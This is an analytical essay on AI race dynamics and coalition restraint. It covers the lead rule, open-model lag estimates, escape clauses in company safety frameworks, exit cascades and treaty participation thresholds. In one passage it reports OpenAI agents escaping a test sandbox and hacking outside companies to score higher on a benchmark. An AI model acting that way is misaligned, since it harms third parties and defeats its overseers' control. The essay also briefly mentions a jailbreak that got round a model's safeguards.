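These results depend on the assumption that being first decides everything. If several companies can profit from AI side by side, they gain much less by cutting corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. It also finds that openness can help as well as hurt, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically.

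*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race as unfolding over time. Two states gain knowledge by chance, in steps, until they reach a level at which the technology is safe. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge gives it the best chance of winning and the highest chance of causing a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1. Because *e* is below 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

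A race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are close. Suppose a state values winning at 0, a disaster at −1 and losing at −*e*, where *e* is larger the more hostile it is to its rival. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it makes an attempt now, it has a 0.39 probability of winning and a 0.11 probability of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. The attempt is therefore worth −0.11 − 0.5*e*, which is better than −*e* whenever *e* is above 0.22, so a sufficiently hostile state will gamble. In the full model, a very hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back until it draws level, so catching up raises the risk.

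The result depends on the assumption that a laggard can win from behind with one successful deployment. If it had to catch up first, it could not take that gamble. This complicates restraint for a coalition, because slowing down brings a distant holdout closer, perhaps into the range where it is most willing to gamble. Whether that happens depends on the holdout's hostility, which outsiders can only guess at.

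### The lead rule

A simple calculation can measure restraint in months, which neither model does. Suppose a coalition leads its fastest outsider by *L* months, meaning that the outsider, at its current speed, needs *L* months to reach what the coalition can do today. The coalition wants to be first to some further capability, such as AI that can run AI research on its own, and at full speed it would get there in *T* months.

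An outsider moving at the same speed needs *L* months to reach the coalition's present position and *T* more to reach the new capability. The coalition must therefore reach that capability within *L* + *T* months, so it can delay by at most *L* months, however it arranges the slowdown.

With a lead of six months, the limits are as follows:

| Months to the capability at full speed | Latest arrival without being overtaken | Slowest average speed |
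|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 33% |
| 6 | 12 | 50% |
| 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 24 | 30 | 80% |

The coalition can use its six-month lead for a single pause or spread the delay over two years, but either way it has only six months in total. If it uses them all, it reaches the dangerous capability at the same time as the holdout and has no time to spare when it needs it. To arrive two months ahead, it can slow down by only four months.

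If the outsider moves at *v* times the coalition's full speed, the available time becomes *L* + *T*(1/*v* − 1). For a capability twelve months away, the six months fall to 3.6 if the outsider is 25% faster and rise to nine if it is 20% slower.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated the same limit in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian states, chiefly China. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. If American companies slow by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the general idea of pacing.

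### Three months or seven

Most estimates of the lead compare closed American models with open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so an estimate of three months depends partly on the date of measurement.

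Closed models have a longer lead over open-weight models in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Its developer, Z.ai, accepted the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October 2026 and gives a May estimate of the average lag on general ability, which was four months. AISI estimated in July that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has broadly held since.

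How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at six to eighteen months.

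All these figures describe released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, which would make the American lead longer than it looks. Chinese companies can keep models private too, so the lead could also be shorter.

For a capability one year away, a three-month lead lets a coalition slow to 80 percent of full speed, and a seven-month lead to about 63 percent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research. Under the lead rule, neither lead gives American companies that much time. They would need Chinese developers to slow as well, which is the last step of Amodei's plan, or a far longer lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, suggests that tighter controls on chips and copying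 might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the extra time Amodei wants.

The calculation so far also assumes that every leading American developer joins. A coalition's lead is measured against the fastest company outside it. If OpenAI or Google stayed out, the lead would probably shrink to weeks, and the coalition could delay very little without falling behind. A refusal by a company two years behind would barely affect how long the coalition could delay, although it could matter a great deal for a weakest-link risk.

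### When followers slow down too

The lead rule assumes that the holdout keeps its speed when the coalition slows. That is too pessimistic if the holdout learns from the leaders, for example through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. *2028* argues that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation of American models and through loopholes in chip export rules. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in this explanation, but copying an advance is clearly easier than discovering it.

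Suppose a share *d* of the holdout's speed comes from following the leaders, and that this share falls in proportion when they slow down. The holdout still covers the first *L* months of ground at its old speed, because the models it is learning from already exist. After that, if the coalition moves at a fraction *r* of full speed, the holdout moves at 1 − *d* + *dr*. With a six-month lead and a capability a year away, the coalition can gain this much time:

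| Share of the holdout's speed that depends on the leaders | Extra time before the holdout overtakes |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | about 9 months |
| Four fifths | about 16 months |
| All | No limit |

Nobody has a reliable figure for this share. It probably differs between companies and could fall quickly if a follower invested in its own research after the leaders slowed.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether the leader delays research or only public release. A rival can distill only a model that it can query, so delaying release protects the lead by denying followers outputs to train on, even while the leader's research continues. But it doesn't prevent accidents inside the leader's own laboratories, such as agents escaping from test environments.

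Amodei also wants to protect the lead directly. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that his September essay called for tighter limits on advanced chips, distillation and access to model weights. These limits would slow a holdout, but limits on distillation would also make it less dependent on the leaders, so it would slow less if the leaders later slowed down. The lead would be longer, but the effect shown in the table above would do less to extend it.

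### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In July 2026, it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a pause in "parts of its frontier-model development", which sounds narrower.

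Neither account gives the length of the pause or how much money or time OpenAI lost to it. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, in early September. It also had an immediate reason of its own to pause, since its systems were breaking into other companies. The case shows that a leading developer can interrupt training during a race and stay near the front, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay mainly to benefit others.

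Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that in November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Six weeks is almost half of Raschka's 93 days. Because OpenAI and Google had not agreed to match the delay, Anthropic was mostly losing ground to them. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to consider the loss large.

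### Whether slowing alone makes the world safer

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". *2028* gives another reason to worry about China taking the lead. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

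Amodei also rejects a unilateral pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but Amodei still wants to slow down. In December, he said the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that outsiders would have to be able to verify the freeze. Amodei put the chance of China joining at "very low" but thought the attempt worthwhile (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

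These are arguments for staying ahead, so they allow any slowdown that doesn't use up the lead. Some critics also doubt that the lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why the United States would still control AI if it did become that powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time to solve alignment and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

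Much of this disagreement depends on how the rival would respond. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can give a rough estimate of that response. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's normally each choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose one team instead makes a public, believable promise of complete safety before the other chooses.

| The rival's behaviour | Chance of disaster without the promise | Chance of disaster with it |
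|---|---|---|
| It does what is best for itself | 50% | 12% |
| It keeps its safety at 0.5 regardless | 50% | 44% |
| It never takes any precautions | 94% | 100% |

In the first row, the rival raises its safety to about 0.82 because it can now win two times out of three without hurrying. The careful team wins less often, but its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. In the last row, the promise lets a team that is certain to cause a disaster win. Whether the promise is sensible therefore depends on the rival, and it works best when the rival believes it and fears a disaster.

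In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They took the opponent's previous choice into account, which gives some hope that one side's caution can encourage the other's. But participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and a careful company in the coalition will face the same temptation if it lets itself be overtaken. Participants in an idealised game risk far less than a government or a company does, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

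Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media's first reaction to Amodei's September proposal was to call it an American containment strategy, while President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since the plan would slow development only as far as America's lead allows while restricting China's chips. A holdout that expects its rivals to keep it permanently behind has little reason to relax, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline might ease that enmity a little without reducing America's lead.

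## How one refusal spreads to the companies that signed

A coalition with enough of a lead to slow down safely may still fall apart, because each member decides for itself how much refusal it will tolerate from others. When a rival refuses, a signatory may leave the agreement, or it may stay and lower its standard under an escape clause, a term that lets it do less if a rival does less. If the commitment is a company's own safety policy, the company can rewrite the policy, with much the same effect as leaving an agreement.

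### What the companies' own policies allow

The joint commitments contain few details, so most of the relevant terms are in each company's own safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deal with rivals most explicitly. The table compares these two with the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

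| Policy | What lets the company do less | Who judges | How far the standard can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | To any level still above the rival's |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | No stated limit |
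| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A rival at or near the most advanced capability lacks strong safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Anthropic, in some cases with its board and trust | To the measures it plans regardless of rivals |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Google | No stated limit |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model already makes the same catastrophe possible | Meta | To the safeguards for a lower risk category |
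| xAI, August 2025 | Its numerical limits do not depend on rivals | xAI | The limits hold until xAI rewrites them |

Google argued in February 2025 that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced a third version of the framework, which covers more kinds of risk.

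Meta built the comparison with competitors into its definitions, so it did not need a separate clause. A model fell into the highest risk category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival has published a model that can do the same, the rating of Meta's model can drop without any announcement. xAI instead set fixed limits on its own models' behaviour, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, and these limits do not change when a competitor behaves badly.

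None of these triggers depends on whether a rival has signed anything. The clause sensibly gives OpenAI no reason to relax its own safeguards when a rival refuses every joint declaration but guards its models well. A signatory that breaks its commitments can trigger the clause as easily as a company that never signed.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's clause applies to systems that could contribute to severe harm, defined in the framework as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area of capability. It must first conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information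 showing that they are stronger.

Fortune (2025) reports that this provision drew criticism when the framework came out. Critics singled out a line that says only that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, but the announcement lists these conditions directly after it. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

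The advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. If that baseline is already high, weaker safeguards may look sufficient. The framework's promise of a public announcement covers formal adjustments but not this ordinary review.

Requiring each company to check that it adds little risk also protects less than it seems to. In the earlier example, each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident if it does not restrain itself. If there is one holdout and one signatory also drops its safeguards, the chance of at least one accident rises from 5 to 9.75 percent, and that signatory can truthfully report that it added less than five percentage points. If all nine signatories drop their safeguards for the same reason, the chance reaches 40 percent. The reasoning is sound only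 for a weakest-link risk, where the holdout alone already creates the full risk.

OpenAI's floor is also relative, so it falls when the worst competitor's standard falls. Suppose five signatories hold themselves to a safety standard of 100 and a holdout has a standard of 20. Under a rule like OpenAI's, all five could in principle drop to 21. If each signatory could instead match only the average of its five competitors, the signatories' standards would fall more slowly, to 84 in the first round, 71 in the second, 61 in the third and below 29 after ten. With a fixed floor of 70, the decline would stop in the third round.

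Events in 2026 tested OpenAI's framework, though not this clause. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with a "Critical" capability, its highest level of danger, until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August. OpenAI had also begun to monitor its most capable models much more closely, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. A competitor that skips the monitoring avoids using that extra computing power, but OpenAI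 does not cite any competitor's conduct in its account as a reason to do less.

The clause may still change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it is building. On 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, the company still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

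### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy contained the industry's best-known promise, which GovAI describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state. By 2025, a note allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

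Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception central to the policy. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. It promises only to advocate for the second set, apart from a few commitments that depend on competitors. The stated reason is a collective action problem in which, if only the careful developers pause, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

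Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up its unilateral promise because it expected rivals to refuse, before any of them had forced it to choose. A company can therefore weaken its commitment just because it expects a holdout.

The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix and remain in version 3.4, from July 2026. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that makes AI progress about twice as fast.

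- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
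- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The case that matters most for this subject falls between the first two. In it, a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay. The second promise requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless competitor is enough to suspend it. Poor information can suspend it too, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to be sure which case applies.

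In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself. He also praises the company for admitting this openly, since he thinks breaking a promise officially shows more integrity than breaking it quietly later.

Both points seem right. The old promise would have been worth little if Anthropic was always going to drop it under pressure. But rivals also use a promise to predict what Anthropic will do, and in an assurance game their own restraint depends on that prediction. OpenAI can no longer assume that Anthropic will stop at a known line, so it has less reason to stop there itself.

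Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high and proceeds partly because others would anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Version 3.1, from April, also makes clear that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Its postponement of a training run in November shows that a company can do more than it has promised, but rivals can't plan around steps it hasn't promised to take.

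### How exits multiply

Exits can spread even when almost everyone wants the agreement to survive. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such chain reactions. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. The first person will riot alone, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the riot stops at one person, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

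The same arithmetic applies to companies leaving an agreement. Suppose six companies have signed, and each will stay unless the number of outsiders exceeds its tolerance. Company A tolerates none, B tolerates one, and so on up to F, which tolerates five. While all six are in, none has a reason to leave. Then F, the most tolerant, leaves for an unrelated reason, perhaps because it has a new owner.

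| Company | Outsiders it tolerates | Outsiders when it decides | Members left if this company alone had tolerated one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A leaves because there is now one outsider. That makes two, so B leaves, and the others follow in turn until no members remain. If A had accepted one outsider, the other four would have had no reason to leave, and all five companies would have stayed. If E had instead been willing to accept one more outsider, only E would have stayed. Anyone trying to stabilise an agreement should therefore start with the member most likely to leave, even if others look more important.

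A also has to become willing to tolerate one outsider before the refusal. Once all six companies are out, that change no longer helps, because a company that returned alone would face five outsiders, and none of the five that might return tolerates more than four. They could restore the agreement only by returning together. A's extra tolerance also doesn't protect against a second refusal. If E also pulled out for reasons of its own, there would be two outsiders, and A, B, C and D would leave in turn.

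Real companies don't publish their tolerances, and they care more about a close rival's refusal than a distant one's. Anthropic comes close to giving a number in its appendix, where it promises to match careful competitors only if no competitor near the most advanced capability is careless. As written, that promise puts Anthropic in A's position, but the company's conduct in November suggests that its real tolerance is higher.

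Tolerance can also rise if a refusal does less harm to the companies that stay. In an early post on cooperation between AI companies, OpenAI argued that a company is more likely to keep to safety standards if it expects to lose less when another company ignores them. OpenAI suggested reporting violations and publishing evidence about the risks of substandard systems. It also mentioned standards that companies must meet to enter a market, which would deny a holdout some of the customers it hoped to win.

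### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

An exit of this kind has already happened in banking. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations support, and grew to more than 140 members. They promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Banks joined voluntarily and could leave at any time without penalty.

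In the United States, Republican politicians accused the members of boycotting oil and gas companies and breaking competition law. Texas, which restricts state business with companies it considers hostile to fossil fuels, was reviewing several banks' membership. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made the pressure harder to wait out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves on the 6th, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
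| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, then most of Canada's largest banks |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks leave, including Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to drop the strict 1.5°C requirement |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| Late August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and asks members to vote on its future |
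| October 2025 | The alliance closes |

The six largest American banks left the alliance within about a month. Each exit may have prompted the next, but the banks could equally have been responding to the same threat. They faced the same politicians and the same election result, so each might have left even if the others had stayed. The later exits are better evidence that refusal spreads. Barclays said it left because most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had enough members to be useful to it. A company that stays only while enough others do would give that reason, although Barclays also does a lot of business in America and had other reasons to avoid a fight there.

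Weakening the rules did not save the alliance. Its members relaxed the temperature requirement in April, after American, Canadian and Japanese banks had left, but three of the biggest European banks still left within four months. The change made membership less demanding, but the American threat applied to all members, whatever their targets.

Many of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its main targets in February 2025, about ten weeks after leaving. The political pressure could explain both decisions, so this one case does not prove that leaving caused the retreat. But it is a reason to doubt an AI company that leaves a joint commitment and promises to keep following it alone.

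The comparison is limited because banks did not fear that an outsider would overtake them with a dangerous new technology. Their alliance also had more than 140 members, so a single exit mattered less than it would among six AI developers.

### Drafting clauses that limit the damage

Banning escape clauses altogether could backfire, because a company that can't relax its promise under pressure may break it or never make it. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that escape clauses can make trade agreements last longer, as long as governments have to give something up to use them. Otherwise, governments would use them whenever it was convenient. Under the AI policies, companies give up fairly little when they use an escape clause. Better drafting could make them give up more and make other companies less likely to follow.

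A fixed floor of measures does the most to stop a downward spiral. Anthropic has something like this in the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against users who want help making known chemical or biological weapons. For automated AI research, where it expects the greatest danger, it lists projects and reports but declines to guarantee a level of safety. A joint commitment could name a few measures that stay in force even if a company refuses to join, such as monitoring models during training and reporting accidents. These also protect the company that takes them, so it gives up relatively little by continuing them when a rival does not. More burdensome measures, such as a delay in training, could remain subject to the clause.

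Public notice makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, and it works best when given in advance. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment but doesn't say when. Anthropic publishes a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which lets outsiders compare the texts but gives them no time to object. If a company had to announce a relaxation 30 days ahead, a rival accused of weak safeguards could fix them or show that the accusation was wrong. Notice has a drawback in the threshold model, because every other signatory learns that one more company is about to do less, but that is probably still better than leaving them to guess.

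California law already requires large developers to publish any significant change to their safety frameworks, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. But this requirement may not cover the clauses discussed here. OpenAI complies with the law through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its clause about rivals is in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply.

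An outside judge would reduce false alarms. Suppose each of five signatories has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards. The chance that at least one of them relaxes by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41 percent. Its lower standard then gives the other four a real reason to relax. If all five relied on one judge with the same error rate, the chance would be 10 percent. The judge would need access to the accused company's safeguards, which a holdout may refuse. The clause should therefore state whether refusing to provide evidence counts against the holdout. If it does, a secretive company can trigger the clause without doing anything dangerous, but if it doesn't, a careless company can avoid triggering it by withholding evidence.

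Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. For now, its trust can request an outside review of its risk reports and must approve the reviewer. The White House accord requires six companies to appoint auditors, who could take on a similar task, but under the accord they only have to assess controls at the company that hired them.

Any lowering of the standard should also expire automatically. OpenAI's clause has no expiry date, so a standard lowered because of one rival's release could stay low after the rival had improved. A better clause would restore the original standard after, say, 90 days unless the judge confirmed that the danger remained. All signatories should return to the original standard on the same date, because a company that has to go first may decide to wait for the others.

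## Minimum-participation clauses

A company that hesitates to be the first to return to a strict standard will also hesitate to be the first to accept one. Under a minimum-participation clause, a commitment binds nobody until a certain number or share of parties has joined, so a company can sign early without the risk of being bound alone.

Almost all environmental treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, according to a survey cited in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012). Some clauses require everyone to join. The convention that protects the north-east Atlantic, for example, needed ratification from every country on its shores. The Paris Call has no minimum-participation clause.

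### How a threshold stops free riding

In the example with ten identical developers, where a developer that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, only a coalition of four was stable. A member of any larger coalition gained by leaving while the others kept restraining themselves.

Suppose the agreement takes effect only if at least eight developers join, and exactly eight do. Each member gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, the agreement lapses, everyone stops complying, and the leaver gets 0, so no member gains by leaving. A ninth developer would get 5.5 as a member but gets 8 outside, so it stays out. The same holds for any threshold from four to ten, so the drafters can choose the size of the coalition by setting the threshold.

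Even with this clause, an agreement can fail simply because everyone expects it to. If too few others sign, a developer gets 0 whether or not it signs, so a developer that expects this outcome has no reason to sign. It also loses nothing if it signs and few others do.

### The rules in Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Under its own terms, each of the three treaties introduced earlier had to meet two conditions before it entered into force (became binding).

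| Treaty | Parties needed | Share needed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55 percent of industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55 percent of estimated world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

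The number of parties matters less than their share of the consumption or emissions being limited. Eleven small countries could have met Montreal's requirement for the number of parties without affecting the ozone layer, but not its requirement for their share of consumption. Montreal took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, with parties that accounted for more than 80 percent of consumption. The Paris Agreement took less than eleven months to enter into force, helped by China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent of world emissions and joined at the same time in September 2016. It was also easy to join because each country sets its own target. Kyoto, which imposed binding limits, took more than seven years to enter into force.

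### Kyoto and the Russian veto

When governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, no single country could block it. To take effect, the treaty needed industrial countries with 55 percent of the emissions that counted, and they could reach that even without the United States, which had the largest share at about 36 percent. The United States withdrew in spring 2001, leaving 63.9 percent. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could then block the treaty by refusing too, because the remaining countries had only 46.5 percent. Japan was in almost as strong a position, because its refusal would have left 55.4 percent, barely above the threshold.

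Russia used its position to win concessions. At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, the other countries nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union made a deal supporting Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin publicly linked this to faster ratification. Russia ratified that November, which raised the total from 44.2 to 61.6 percent. The treaty took effect 90 days later.

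Russia had also negotiated an easy target in 1997. It only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, so it had a large surplus of emission permits to sell. But the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, and its withdrawal made the surplus much less valuable. This may help explain why Russia wanted something more before it ratified.

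The clause protected Japan and the European Union from being legally bound while most other industrial countries were not. It also gave them a reason to keep trying to persuade Russia to join. But it did not bring back the United States. It also secured almost no extra cuts from Russia, because it counted a country's past emissions regardless of what that country had promised about future ones.

The clause also did not keep anyone in the treaty. When Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, Kyoto stayed in force for the others. This is the normal rule under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its text says so. The agreement in the ten-developer example lapses whenever membership falls below the threshold, but in most real treaties the threshold applies only at the start, so members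 stop being pivotal once the treaty takes effect. An AI commitment that relied on the threshold to keep its members would have to say that it lapses if too many leave.

### How high to set the threshold

If all ten developers are willing to join, the best threshold is ten. Each member adds 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 to the group's total payoff, so the total with *m* members is 6.5*m*. But some companies may refuse whatever happens, perhaps because the owner dislikes all such agreements or the government forbids them.

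Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of being such a company. If at least *m* of the ten are willing, exactly *m* join, since any other willing developers do better by staying out. If fewer are willing, the agreement lapses and everyone gets 0. The expected total is 6.5*m* multiplied by the chance that at least *m* are willing. The table also shows the results for other chances of refusal.

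| Threshold | Expected total if each refuses with 1% probability | With 10% | With 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8 | 22.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 58.3 | 43.1 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 52.0 | 48.4 | 19.9 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 44.9 | 29.6 |
| 6 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 25.7 |

If each of the ten has a 10 percent chance of refusing, all ten are willing to join only 35 percent of the time, so requiring unanimity wastes most of the possible gain. The best threshold is eight. A threshold of seven yields 3.5 less and a threshold of ten yields almost 26 less, so setting it slightly too low is much safer than setting it too high. Requiring unanimity is best only when the chance of refusal is very low, around 1 percent.

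One important assumption here is that developers' refusals are independent. Suppose instead that five of the developers are American and follow Washington, the other five are Chinese and follow Beijing, and each government independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. A threshold of eight now fails whenever a threshold of ten does, because either government's refusal removes five companies. Both thresholds succeed 81 percent of the time, so the drafters might as well ask for all ten.

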